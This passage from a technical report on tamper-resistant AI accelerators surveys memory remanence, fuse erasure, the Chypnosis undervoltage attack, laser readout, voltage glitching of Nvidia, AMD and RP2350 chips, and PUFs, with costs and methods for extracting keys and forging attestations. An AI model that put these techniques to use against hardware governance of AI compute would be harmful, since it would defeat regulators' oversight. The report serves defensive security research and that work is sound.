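Resuming the erasure only helps if someone switches the chip back on. An attacker who has cut the power can leave it off and examine the memory with other instruments.

### What stays behind in memory

Battery-backed SRAM is the easiest kind of memory to clear because an alarm circuit can overwrite it or disconnect the battery without relying on the owner's power supply. Its weakness is data remanence, the traces of its contents that remain after erasure or loss of power. Cold and age both prolong these traces. Anderson reports that after one security module had run for years with the same master keys, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took the old keys' values when it was powered on.

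Whether 90% is enough to recover the key depends on the key's length. A 56-bit key, a common length in banking for decades, would have about six wrong bits. There are about 37 million ways to choose up to six bits to correct, and an ordinary computer can try them all in under a minute. A 256-bit key with the same error rate has about 10³⁵ candidates, too many to search, although values computed from the key and left elsewhere in memory could narrow them down. Designers can also prevent the problem by inverting the stored bits at regular intervals, so that no cell holds one value for long.

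Testing a sample of memory chips does not show how long traces will last in later batches. Anderson notes that a product can pass a remanence test with one make of SRAM and fail it with the same make bought a year later, because the memory manufacturer has no reason to keep remanence constant. Flash can also retain traces after erasure. In 2005 Skorobogatov recovered data from microcontroller flash that had been erased several times, which helps explain why Microchip's procedure repeats the erasure.

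Fuses are harder to clear because a bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so a chip erases a key by turning every bit into a 1. In Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, firmware sends a separate command for each word of 32 or 64 bits, according to Caliptra's *Zeroization Programmer's Guide*. Erasing a 256-bit key therefore takes at least four operations, and the chip needs power throughout. ZeroRISC explains that blowing fuses takes a lot of electric charge, so the chip cannot blow them all at once.

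Some fuses never blow because of manufacturing variations, but the key can still be protected. If 10% of the fuses in a 256-bit key failed to blow, an attacker would learn about 26 bits and still have to guess the other 230.

An interrupted erasure is more dangerous. If the power fails after the chip has erased one of the secret's four 64-bit words, an attacker who reads the other three has 2⁶⁴ possibilities left to try. If the secret is a symmetric root key, 10,000 accelerators that each test ten billion keys a second would try them all in about two days.

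Both Caliptra and ZeroRISC recommend setting a marker before erasure begins, so that if the chip loses power partway through, it does not treat the remaining data as valid when it restarts. The marker restricts only the chip's own circuits, so someone who images the fuses directly can ignore it.

ZeroRISC designed its method for cooperative owners who want to dispose of chips safely at the end of their service life. OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* notes that a reset during programming can corrupt fuses, but treats this as a minor concern because nearly all programming takes place in secure, controlled settings. After a tamper alarm, however, the attacker would have the device and could cut its power during the erasure. A key stored in fuses is therefore poorly suited to tamper response unless the device has its own energy store and enough warning to finish erasing the key.

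### Erasing firmware

Although an accelerator cannot run without firmware, erasing the firmware can be less effective than erasing one small key. If every chip of a model runs the same image, a single leaked copy can restore them all. Secure boot accepts the copy because it carries the manufacturer's genuine signature, and rollback protection accepts it if it is recent enough.

Manufacturers often distribute firmware as an ordinary update, and an attacker can then get a copy without a leak. In that case, wiping the firmware delays the attacker only until they reload it. Even if they have to open a chip to reload it, they still end up with a working accelerator.

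The wipe has a lasting effect only if it erases something that can't be replaced from another chip. A manufacturer could encrypt each chip's firmware under a key unique to that chip and have the chip erase that key when it detects tampering. Firmware copied from another chip would then be useless, as long as the start-up code runs only firmware encrypted for that particular chip. The manufacturer would also have to protect its list of keys, since anyone who obtained it could undo every wipe.

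Erasing the device identity key stops the chip from signing attestations, so an attacker cannot impersonate it to a regulator. But the chip can still perform matrix multiplication, so the erasure does not stop a smuggler who only wants to train models and never intended to answer a regulator's challenge. To prevent unauthorised use, the chip's ability to compute must depend on data that is erased when tampering is detected.

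A chip can respond to tampering by destroying data that is not secret. If the alarm overwrites the manufacturer's public key in the fuses with all ones, secure boot will reject any image, including genuine images, and nobody can restore the fuses. The irreversibility that makes fuses awkward for protecting a secret is useful here, but it also makes the effects of a false alarm permanent.

### Disabling the chip for good

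Petrie and Aarne want permanent disablement for flexHEG. A designer could provide it with fuses or antifuses, a damaging voltage, or a reactive material.

Fuses are the most mature option, since they are already standard in commercial chips. One region of ZeroRISC's fuse memory records the chip's lifecycle stage, such as in service or returned to the manufacturer, and ZeroRISC says that erasing this region would make the chip unusable. ZeroRISC and Caliptra both block such erasure by default, but a tamper response could trigger it deliberately. The computing circuits would remain intact, however, so an attacker who can edit the die might be able to bypass the check that reads the fuses.

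Overvoltage would damage the chip's circuits, so repairing one check would not make the chip work again. The device would need stored energy to apply the overvoltage, because a competent attacker would disconnect the power first. There is little public evidence about how reliably this would work on an accelerator.

Militaries have used reactive materials since at least the Second World War, when one American cipher machine came with thermite charges. Anderson describes later devices that seal memory chips in steel cans with just enough thermite to destroy them without releasing gas. The idea is experimental for AI chips. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a conference talk, reported eight tests with explosives on the Nvidia P100, an accelerator from 2016. Four destroyed or shattered the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left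 it intact or had no clear effect.

The speaker argued that physical destruction gives stronger guarantees than zeroization and that the method was ready for immediate deployment. The claim that it is ready is hard to reconcile with the work the speaker left for later, including containment, certification for transport and integration with tamper sensors. The fleet of 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example had 100 false alarms a year, and with this method each one would cause an accidental explosion in a data centre.

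Whichever method a designer chooses, the chip should erase its keys first. A laboratory may still be able to read the fuses in a burnt-out accelerator, and an impersonator could then use the identity key stored in them.

### IBM's coprocessors

For decades, IBM has sold devices that detect tampering and erase their keys in response. In a 1991 white paper for its 4753 module, the company divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. The early 4753 was a defence against knowledgeable insiders, and its successor, the 4758, against funded organisations. Anderson considers this classification dated because outsiders now rent equipment that only national laboratories once had.

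If anyone cuts through the 4758's sensing mesh, the alarm circuit clears the keys. A solid aluminium shield inside the mesh stops radio signals from leaking out, and filters on the power supply block signals that might leave along the wires. The shield is inside so that an attacker cannot cut a slot in it to act as an antenna without first breaching the mesh. According to Anderson, the later 4765 differs little apart from fixes for bugs that his group found.

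Anderson and Bond extracted keys from the 4758 through its banking software without damaging the mesh or changing the temperature, so the sensors had nothing to detect. The software inherited most of its flaws from older encryption devices it had to remain compatible with, and most competing modules were worse. New flaws kept appearing because Visa occasionally required new operations to support features of its payment network.

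Other makers had similar problems. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in a Gemalto security module that let them install their own persistent firmware, which could export every secret. Tamper response does not stop this kind of attack because it needs no physical interference.

Even if accelerator designers solve the heat problem, they cannot copy the IBM module directly, because IBM's scheme depends on keeping the keys in memory that an alarm can clear on battery power. An accelerator with its identity key in fuses would need to move that key into battery-backed memory, with the shipping problems described above, or regenerate it from a PUF at each power-up.

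### Chypnosis: sensors that could not save the key

Mitard and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker interferes with the tamper response of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic circuits a customer can configure after manufacture. Some instruments can read the values stored in a chip's registers, but they need far longer than one clock cycle, so the attacker has to stop the clock. Designers therefore build secure chips to erase their registers when they detect a stopped clock or an abnormal voltage.

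The Chypnosis attack rapidly lowers the supply voltage to a level at which the logic stops switching but the memory keeps its contents. Yuval Yarom, one of the researchers, explains in Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* that the name combines "chip" and "hypnosis". The researchers tried the attack on four defences.

| Defence | Did an alarm register? | Did the data survive? |
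|---|---|---|
| Two published designs for detecting a stopped clock, on an AMD FPGA | Yes | Yes |
| AMD's built-in voltage monitor | No | Yes |
| Anti-tamper module in Microchip's PolarFire SoC, set to erase the chip | No, in successful attempts | Yes |
| OpenTitan's alert handler on an AMD FPGA, with AMD's voltage monitor as its sensor | Not in time | Yes |

The clock detectors raised the alarm as designed, but the attack had already stopped the logic needed to overwrite the registers, so detection did not protect the data. In the inequality above, T ended when the erasing circuit stopped working, long before anyone had read a key. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* acknowledges that the attacker has unlimited time after that point.

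AMD's monitor and Microchip's module both detected slower voltage drops, so they were not simply defective. The AMD monitor failed to detect the fast drop at every clock speed tested. The Microchip module did better when its clock ran faster, which supports the researchers' explanation that the attack is too fast for the sensor.

OpenTitan's alert handler controls the chip's response to alarms. It normally notifies the processor first. If the processor does not respond in time, the handler escalates by itself through stages that can include lowering privileges, erasing keys and resetting the chip. Mitard and colleagues configured it to skip the slow stages and respond in hardware within as few as four clock cycles, but it still did not overwrite the key registers.

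The test used an FPGA version of OpenTitan with an AMD sensor that was itself too slow, so it does not quite show that the handler would fail in a finished chip. The researchers argue that even with an instant sensor, their equipment could drop the voltage faster than the handler's minimum delay of 0.17 microseconds. This is a prediction, because the fastest drop they report was slower than that.

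They then used a laser microscope to read whether a register in the frozen chip held a 0 or a 1. Microscopes of this kind are used to analyse faulty chips and rent for a few hundred dollars an hour. They also used standard radio-frequency instruments to recover one byte of a key from OpenTitan's encryption circuit. The circuit splits its key into three random-looking shares to protect against such measurements, but they recovered all three shares of that byte. They did not extract a complete key, but they expect that they could by repeating the measurement for each byte, since the chip stays frozen.

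The attack might be harder on an accelerator. The researchers used development boards with easy access to the power supply, and on one of them they removed components that would have smoothed the voltage. FPGAs also have larger internal capacitances than chips with fixed circuits, which may make them more vulnerable. However, the built-in sensors that failed were fixed circuits, and AMD considers the attack generally applicable to any chip that lacks an effective response to low voltage.

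### The manufacturers' replies and a circuit that does respond

The researchers informed AMD, Microchip and OpenTitan in June 2025. AMD published its bulletin that September and believes that its Kintex-7 and Artix-7 FPGAs are affected. As of the bulletin's December 2025 revision, AMD was still investigating twelve other product lines. AMD also says that well-designed applications keep keys in registers only briefly. That is sound advice, but an owner who can request an attestation can choose when the chip loads its identity key.

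Microchip confirmed in *PSIRT-118* (2025) that the PolarFire SoC is affected. It judged the risk to the keys that protect a customer's FPGA configuration to be extremely low, because the chip derives these keys from a PUF in several steps and uses them only during programming, which usually happens in a trusted place. The second reason is weak when the attacker owns the chip, since the owner decides where and how often to program it.

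Both companies recommend the countermeasure that Mitard and colleagues developed, which keeps the clock detector but changes how the registers clear. Many registers have a reset input that works without a clock pulse, and the researchers found that this input still functions at the reduced voltage. But resetting every register to zero would create a new leak, because the power drawn at that instant reveals how many of the bits were ones. They therefore store each bit in a pair of registers, one with the true value and the other with its opposite. A random choice made in advance determines which register holds which value. When the detector triggers a reset, one register of every pair goes to 0 and the other to 1, so the power drawn no longer reveals the bits.

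The researchers built this on the AMD and Microchip FPGAs, and it withstood their attack on both. On a small encryption circuit, it raised power consumption from 116 to 143 milliwatts, cut the top clock speed by 23% and almost tripled the amount of logic. The earlier clock detector, which the attack defeats, already accounted for most of the added power and logic. An accelerator would need the circuit only around the registers that handle keys, so the overhead would be small relative to the whole chip.

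AMD believes the countermeasure can be effective but has not confirmed this. Owners of existing FPGAs can add it by reconfiguring them, but an accelerator's designer has to include it in the die design before manufacture.

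## Hardening a chip against decapping and glitching

A tamper response protects a key only if a sensor detects the attack, so designers also try to make the chip harder to attack. Decapping means removing a chip's package to reach the die. Glitching means briefly disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or circuits to cause an error that helps the attacker, such as accepting firmware the chip should reject.

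### What the attacker opens and what survives

Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* classifies physical attacks by whether they penetrate the passivation layer, a thin glass coating over the finished circuits.

| Class | What the attacker opens | What survives | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive | Nothing on the chip, though often the case around it | A working chip | Voltage glitching; measuring power consumption |
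| Semi-invasive | The package, but not the passivation layer | Usually a working chip | Laser faults; reading memory with light |
| Invasive | The passivation layer, and often the wiring beneath it | Sometimes a working chip, sometimes only images | Probing with needles; circuit editing; grinding away layers |

Some attackers need the chip to survive key extraction more than others do. A smuggler who wants a decoy to answer for an accelerator that is abroad needs the accelerator to keep working after the key is extracted. Someone who wants to forge attestations can destroy the chip, because the copied identity key works without the chip until the manufacturer revokes the certificate. Anderson considers destructive readout of limited interest when every device has a different key, but forging attestations is an exception.

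Attackers combine decapping and glitching by destroying a few chips to learn how to glitch the rest. IOActive's *Bits to Binary to Bootloader to Glitch* (2024) describes how the security company ground down a sample chip and recovered all 16 kilobytes of its read-only memory from images. The result matched an electronic copy exactly. A polishing turntable, diamond abrasives and an optical microscope can be enough for this. Read-only memory usually holds start-up code, which an attacker can study to find where a glitch would be useful. IOActive estimated that glitching equipment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars.

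### What a bare die gives an attacker

Attackers can image much more of a chip than one memory. According to Anderson, Chinese laboratories charge about 30 cents per logic gate to reconstruct a chip's circuits, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors. At four transistors per gate, reconstructing all of it at the same rate would cost $6 billion, although much of the chip consists of repeated blocks that would need to be reconstructed only once. An attacker who knows where the root of trust is could reconstruct only that part, which would cost $300,000 if it had a million gates.

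Microprobing means placing fine needles on a chip's wires while the chip runs. The usual target is the bus, the set of wires that carries data between memory and processor. Unless the chip disguises its calculations, a recording from a single bus wire can be enough to recover a key. Circuit editing uses a focused ion beam to cut wires or deposit new ones, with a precision of tens of nanometres. It can reconnect a test circuit that the factory disabled, and some test circuits can read out the whole memory.

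Attackers can also use light to read some data from a chip without touching its circuits. A laser changes the current through a transistor by an amount that depends on whether the transistor is on or off, which reveals the stored bit. Transistors also emit a little light when they switch. Around 2009, Sergei Skorobogatov read encryption keys from an Actel FPGA using a light detector sold to amateur astronomers. Anderson had advised on that chip's design, and its makers had built in countermeasures to every attack they knew of.

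Wiring covers the transistors on the front of a die, but infrared light with a wavelength of about 1.1 micrometres (µm) can reach them through the silicon at the back. In a flip-chip package, the kind that accelerators use, the die lies face down on its connections and its back faces the cooler. An attacker exposes the back of the silicon by removing the cooler and, if there is one, the metal lid. With older kinds of package, they first have to grind or etch their way in.

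In 2018 Heiko Lohrke and colleagues used a laser to read a 256-bit decryption key from the battery-backed memory of a Xilinx UltraScale FPGA. The main power was off, so the chip's countermeasures could not respond. The attack took less than seven hours to develop. An attacker would have to get through the sensing mesh of IBM's security modules before aiming a laser at their battery-backed memory. A bare accelerator has no such mesh.

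Thilo Krachenfels and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can extract a chip's key without knowing its layout. On three hardware platforms, they took laser measurements of a training device with a known key and used them to predict the keys of other devices of the same kind.

### Shields, encryption and buried wiring

| Defence | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shield in the top metal layer | Needles and ion beams from the front | The back of the die, and attacks while the chip is off |
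| Encrypted memory and buses | Reading secrets directly from memory cells or bus wires | The circuit that decrypts them |
| Buried and scattered wiring | Finding a wire and reaching it from the front | The back, which is closest to the lowest wires |
| Fragile structures near the secret | Cutting or thinning the silicon there | Light that passes through without damage |

Some makers route working signals through the shield, so an attacker who cuts a wire has to repair it before the chip will run. Hard coatings such as silicon carbide also slow down work with an ion beam. These measures add hours of skilled work to an attack from the front of the chip.

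Encryption forces the attacker to find the circuit that decrypts the data. IOActive says this circuit may be a few dozen logic cells among 100,000, though its heat or light can reveal its position when the chip decrypts repeatedly. The chip must also check that nobody has altered the encrypted data. In 1995 Markus Kuhn defeated a processor with an encrypted bus without first finding its key. The processor ran whatever encrypted instructions he supplied, and he gradually worked out the encryption from their visible effects. Skorobogatov used a similar method in 2017 to break an automotive chip.

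Designers can put sensitive wires in the lowest metal layers and scatter a circuit's gates at random among others. Anderson thought designers could hide security circuits among the billions of other transistors in a large chip. Krachenfels and colleagues weakened that argument when their software found the relevant places without a map.

A fragile structure is a part that the chip needs in order to work and that an attacker has to damage to reach the secret. It could be a power line, or a physical feature from which the chip derives its key. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest embedding parts in materials that are difficult to work with, which would make modifying chips on an industrial scale more expensive.

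Scott Best (2024) of the chip-security company Rambus told designers in a conference keynote that they could prevent only reverse engineering that is fast and easily affordable.

### Smaller features, stacked memory and backside power

A lens cannot focus light of wavelength λ to a spot much smaller than

d = λ / (2 · NA)

where NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles. At 1.1 µm, a good lens in air (NA = 0.7) gives a spot 0.8 µm across. TSMC's 5-nanometre process fits a memory cell into about 0.021 square micrometres, so that spot would cover about 24 cells. A silicon lens pressed against the chip (NA of about 3) reduces it to 0.2 µm, or one or two cells. Small features therefore make optical readout harder and call for better equipment, but they do not rule it out.

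An attacker can cause an error without isolating a single cell. Anderson reports laser faults on 28-nanometre chips with a spot of about a micrometre, much larger than the transistors. Such faults are less precise, however, which helps protect a chip designed so that only a specific pattern of bits unlocks anything.

Small features protect a chip only for a limited time, because manufacturers need to find faults in new chips and toolmakers develop instruments that can examine the newest circuits. O'Gara and colleagues point out that these instruments also help attackers, and that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper. They also note that more metal layers and more complex packaging can make a security feature harder to locate, but also make it harder for defenders to find a malicious circuit.

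In today's accelerators, stacked memory usually sits beside the compute die on a shared base called an interposer. The memory does not cover the back of the compute die or protect a key that never leaves that die. The arrangement also gives an attacker more connections to tap and parts to separate. O'Gara and colleagues suggest designing the parts to check one another's identities and stop working in new combinations. They cite reports that assembly lines were rebuilding consumer graphics cards for data centres in November 2023. Stacking a die directly on top of the root of trust would protect it better, because an attacker would have to remove or see through the upper die.

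Backside power delivery moves the wires that supply power to the back of the die. The metal there would block much of the light that optical attacks need, and an attacker who stripped it away would cut power to the circuits they wanted to watch. But the attacker could still take the die apart layer by layer to read a key stored in fuses, because that does not require a running chip. Backside power delivery also does little against voltage glitching. None of the experiments in this section used a chip with backside power.

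### Why attackers glitch the signature check

At the end of secure boot, the processor either runs the firmware or, if the signature is wrong, jumps to an error routine. Forging a signature is computationally infeasible, but an error in executing a single instruction can make the processor run firmware with an invalid signature. The attacker's code then runs early in start-up, often before the chip has locked away its keys.

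The attacker can also try as often as they like, because each restart repeats the same steps at nearly the same moments. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attacker makes r attempts per second, the average time to success is

t = 1 / (p · r)

Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* that the speed of a glitching attack can matter more than its reliability. A glitch that works 1% of the time at 300 attempts per second succeeds after a third of a second on average, while one that works 10% of the time at three attempts per second takes more than three seconds.

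### Detectors, repeated checks and lockstep processors

A glitch detector monitors the supply voltage or clock and stops the chip when it detects a disturbance. Nvidia has patented a version in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor one another. Bittner and colleagues consider it promising but warn that some glitches could cause an error without triggering the detector. The Chypnosis experiments showed a similar limit, since the voltage could fall faster than the sensors responded.

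The value of a detector depends on what the chip does next. Suppose that each glitch has a 1% chance of causing the desired error and, independently, a 90% chance of detection. If the chip merely halts, the attacker restarts it and needs 1,000 attempts on average, which may take minutes. If the chip erases its key at the first alarm, the chance of success before erasure is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9) ≈ 0.11%

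so the attacker would use up about 900 chips for each key. That is an enormous increase in cost, but it makes every false alarm destructive, with the consequences for a large fleet described earlier.

Repeating a check forces the attacker to cause several errors in one start-up. If one glitch succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, two independent ones succeed together once in a million. At ten attempts per second, the average time to succeed rises from under two minutes to 28 hours. Random delays between the checks reduce the attacker's odds further by making the second glitch harder to time. If the second check can fall at any of 100 moments, the average rises to almost four months. These figures assume that the attacker cannot observe the delay and that, apart from timing, the second glitch is as hard as the first.

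A redundant encoding protects a stored decision. If 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", flipping one bit reverses the decision. A designer can instead use 0110 for "yes" and 1001 for "no" and treat the other 14 values as an attack. To reverse the decision, an attacker would then have to flip all four bits, two from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. A disturbance that forces every bit to 0 or every bit to 1 produces an invalid value.

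Lockstep processors execute the same instructions in parallel while a circuit compares their results. If an error in one makes the results differ, the circuit raises an alarm. A voltage glitch could affect both processors in the same way, so designers often run one a few clock cycles behind the other. The comparison circuit also needs protection, because disabling it removes the benefit of the second processor.

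Most of these defences rely on redundancy, and the software that turns a chip design into a circuit can undo some of them by removing redundant logic. lowRISC, the organisation that manages OpenTitan, therefore places barriers in the design that the software may not optimise across, and then checks the resulting circuit. One such check found an exploitable weakness in OpenTitan's lockstep processors, and the engineers fixed it before manufacture.

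lowRISC has also published a framework of more than 230 physical tests, which runs on prototypes and finished chips. It supports voltage glitching and electromagnetic pulses, and partner organisations contribute laser equipment. lowRISC's account explains how the tests work but gives no results from finished chips. It shows that the developers look for these weaknesses, but not how much an attack on OpenTitan would cost.

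### Cheap attacks on Nvidia and AMD processors

Bittner and colleagues attacked the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip that combines processors with a GPU and that carmakers have used for driver assistance and dashboard displays. The chip contains a factory-testing loader that accepts unsigned code, and fuses disable this loader before sale. They used voltage glitching to defeat the fuse check, rather than the signature check, and re-enable the loader.

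Finding the right moment for the glitch took about eight hours with cheap, readily available equipment. After that, the attack usually succeeded in under two seconds. The researchers extracted the protected start-up code and the keys held in fuses and registers, and used them to decrypt the next stage of Nvidia's firmware. An attacker could also keep control of the chip by attaching a small device to the board that repeats the glitch at every start-up.

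Nvidia reproduced the attack, confirmed that it affects the Tegra X2 and earlier chips, and said that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For existing products, it suggested epoxy, metal shielding and capacitors embedded in the circuit board, which make the power supply harder to reach and disturb. Bittner and colleagues replied that an attacker targeting a single chip could move it to a custom board.

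Nvidia already knew how to defend against such attacks in software. Leaked start-up code for a revised version of the older Tegra X1 contained most of the countermeasures the researchers would have recommended, but the X2 did not use them.

AMD's processors contain a small security processor that acts as their root of trust. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) introduced a voltage attack on AMD's Epyc server chips that made the security processor accept a false version of the public key it uses to check firmware. *faulTPM* (2023) adapted the attack to Ryzen desktop and laptop chips of the Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations, whose cores are made on a 7-nanometre process.

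The equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for test probes. With practice, the researchers could attack a new device in two to three hours. They obtained a secret unique to each chip or, on Zen 3, an equally useful value computed from it. The chip uses this secret to derive the keys that protect its built-in security module, which can hold disk-encryption and login keys. With either value, the researchers could unlock the module's stored data in about 15 minutes without further glitching.

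Zen 3 shows how hard it is to protect a secret after the root of trust has failed. AMD had blocked the method used to read the raw secret on older chips, but the researchers' code could still make the chip perform the first step of the key derivation, and the result unlocked everything that depended on it. An accelerator with a hidden identity key would have the same problem if unauthorised firmware could make it sign attestations. The attacker could obtain false attestations for as long as they controlled the chip, even without a copy of the key.

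The glitch exploits hardware and permanent start-up code, so AMD could not easily fix it in chips already sold. *faulTPM* predicted a fix in the next generation at the earliest, and noted that Intel's equivalent component already had circuits to detect such faults.

### The RP2350 challenge

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the fuses of its new RP2350 microcontroller. The chip has glitch detectors and a coprocessor dedicated to catching errors. According to slides from a USENIX workshop, the coprocessor delays instructions, checks that steps happen in order and validates yes-or-no values, among other things. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four winning attacks and a fifth by Hextree, a team the company had hired.

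| Attack | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted power to the fuse memory | Re-enabled debugging, which exposed the secret | Changes to the fuse memory in a later version of the chip |
| Voltage glitch during a restart command | Ran unsigned code | A setting that disables one type of restart |
| Laser pulse through the back during the signature check | Passed unsigned firmware as genuine | Stronger start-up code in a later version |
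| Two electromagnetic pulses during start-up | Left protected fuses readable | A setting that disables loading firmware over USB |
| Imaging with a focused ion beam | Partly read the fuses | Storing secrets in an encoded form |

The first attack exploited one of the chip's own countermeasures. To detect power failures, the chip read a known pattern from the fuse memory alongside its security settings. When the power failed at the right moment, the memory kept returning this pattern, and the chip accepted it as the settings. The pattern included the value that permits debugging.

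In Hextree's tests, the glitch detectors caught many voltage glitches at their highest sensitivity, but enough got through for an attack to remain feasible. Electromagnetic pulses affected a small part of the chip without disturbing the detectors. Hextree could also measure the supposedly random delays from outside the chip and fairly reliably cause two errors in one start-up. Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its detectors work and how difficult it is to cause several errors.

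It also revised its view of lasers. Kévin Courdesses had built his own laser system for the signature-check attack, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the cost of such systems at under €1,000. That removes most of the price difference between voltage and laser glitching, though a laser attacker still has to expose the die.

The fuse readout is the closest to the problem of a fused identity key. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, imaged the fuse memory for IOActive. Their method could not separate two neighbouring cells, so it showed only whether at least one of them held a 1. If neither did, the attacker knows both bits. Otherwise, three combinations remain. For a random 256-bit key stored in 128 pairs, the uncertainty left is on average

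128 × ¾ × log₂ 3 ≈ 152 bits

which is still far too much to search. A 128-bit key would be left with about 76 bits. The 10,000 accelerators in the earlier example, each testing ten billion keys a second, would need about 24 years to try every possibility, and a state with more chips could do it sooner.

Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit as either 01 or 10. Every pair then contains a 1, so an attacker learns nothing from the image, but this takes twice as many fuses. IOActive thinks an attacker could separate the cells by editing the circuit, with some effort for each bit. Raspberry Pi therefore also recommends storing a larger block of encoded data and hashing it to obtain the key, so that the attacker has to recover far more bits.

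Raspberry Pi strengthened the start-up code in the A4 version of the RP2350. In *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, Plin (2026) then recovered a 128-bit test secret from an A4 chip with its glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity, using equipment that cost about $250,000. The chip stores eight copies of the setting that disables debugging, and any three are enough to enforce it. But a single register can override that setting while the chip runs, and Plin changed two of the register's bits with laser pulses through the back of the chip. The firmware normally blocks access to the secret during start-up, so Plin used a recovery mode that stops before the firmware runs.

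The experiment shows that a well-protected setting does not help if the circuit that enforces it has a weaker override. It is less informative about the cost of attacking a deployed chip. Plin mapped the sensitive spots by running custom firmware on the same chip before locking it. A real attacker would have to map one chip and use that map on another, which the experiment did not test. The difference between €1,000 and $250,000 also does not measure what the A4 changes achieved, since Plin did not try to find the cheapest equipment that would work.

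### What carries over to accelerators

None of these experiments used a data-centre AI accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had extensively tested existing tamper protections on such chips. How far the results apply to accelerators depends on the type of attack.

Voltage glitching is the best-supported threat. It worked on AMD processors with 7-nanometre cores, including server chips, so a modern manufacturing process does not by itself prevent it. An accelerator's main power supply would be difficult to disturb, because it delivers more than 1,000 amperes through many capacitors. But the root of trust may use another supply, as on the Tegra X2, where the boot processor and the GPU had different supply lines. Nvidia says it has added countermeasures to its later Tegra chips, but that does not show how its data-centre GPUs would respond to glitching.

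The exposed back of a flip-chip package would make laser attacks easier. The attacker has to remove the cooler, but attacking secure boot requires only the root of trust to run, which produces little heat compared with the arithmetic circuits. Finding where to aim the laser is a greater obstacle. Plin searched a chip with 1.37 square millimetres of logic, while an H100 die covers 814 square millimetres. Plin could also run custom firmware that made the target register emit light, but secure boot would block that firmware on a locked accelerator. Lohrke showed that optical readout works on a 20-nanometre FPGA, but not that it works on the much smaller cells of a current accelerator.

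IOActive expects its method for reading fuses to work on all antifuse-based memories, but IOActive had not tried it on other designs or manufacturing processes when Raspberry Pi published the results. Whether the method threatens an accelerator depends on what kind of fuse the manufacturer uses and how it encodes the key, and manufacturers rarely publish these details.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers could begin with FPGAs if chip designers will not cooperate with tests. FPGAs would be a poor substitute for the actual chip in glitching tests. lowRISC does not test faults on FPGA prototypes of OpenTitan, because the results often do not match the behaviour of the finished chip. A reliable estimate of the cost of glitching an accelerator will therefore require tests on the accelerator itself, preferably with the manufacturer's help.

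## What a physically unclonable function is

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or object that takes an input, called a challenge, and gives an output, called a response, that depends on tiny manufacturing variations. Two chips with the same design respond differently to the same challenge, but each chip gives nearly the same response every time. The chip regenerates its key from this response at power-up.

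Maes (2012) compares PUFs to human biometrics. Nobody can grow a second finger with the same print, but someone can copy the print from a good photograph.

### What "unclonable" means

"Unclonable" means that nobody, including the manufacturer, can make a second object with the same responses, because the variations are too small for a factory to control. *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) points out that a counterfeiter would have to make a huge number of chips and measure each one to find a match.

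A PUF can be physically unclonable even if an attacker can read its responses or imitate it in software. An attacker who reads a response can store it in ordinary memory and compute the same key from it. If the responses follow a simple rule, software can learn the rule and predict them. The international standard for PUFs, ISO/IEC (2020), therefore lists physical unclonability, mathematical unclonability (resistance to prediction) and tamper resistance as separate requirements. *A Formal Foundation for the Security Features of Physical Functions* also treats unclonability and unpredictability as distinct properties.

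Physical unclonability is the least important of these properties for an AI accelerator, because a smuggler with a decoy computer needs a copy of the chip's key rather than a second chip with the same transistors.

### From glass beads to silicon

The idea comes from *Physical one-way functions*, Pappu's 2001 doctoral thesis at MIT. Pappu's tokens were small pieces of epoxy filled with glass spheres. A laser shining through one produced a speckled pattern, which a camera recorded and software reduced to 2,400 bits. About half the bits differed between unrelated patterns, and about a quarter changed when the researchers measured the same token again after handling it. Drilling a hole half a millimetre wide in a token changed 46% of the bits, almost as many as switching to another token. Scientific American reported that each token cost a penny to make.

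Reading these tokens required a laser and a camera. Gassend and colleagues moved the measurement onto the chip. They programmed several FPGAs with an identical circuit, in which a signal ran around a loop of logic gates while a counter recorded its laps. The loop's speed varied by 0.5% to 3% between FPGAs, but by only 0.003% between repeated measurements on one FPGA.

Temperature was a bigger problem, since warming the chip from 25 to 50 °C changed the speed by 5%. Heat slows all the loops on a chip by similar proportions, so the researchers divided one loop's speed by another's, which reduced the effect of temperature to 0.01%. They estimated that ten such measurements could distinguish 10 billion chips, although they plotted results for only four chips. Ten billion possibilities are enough for an identifier but far too few for a secret key, because a computer could try them all in seconds.

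### How an SRAM cell starts up

Jorge Guajardo and colleagues introduced the SRAM PUF in 2007. It uses ordinary static memory, which most chips already contain. Each cell stores one bit in a pair of inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter feeds the other, so the cell has two stable states: the first inverter outputs 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Without power the cell holds neither. When the power comes on, it chooses a state as follows:

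1. The supply voltage rises and both inverters start to raise their outputs.
2. One inverter contains a transistor with a slightly lower threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on, so its output rises first.
3. That output feeds the other inverter and pushes the other output down.
4. The cell settles at 0 or 1 and stays there until something overwrites it or the power goes off.

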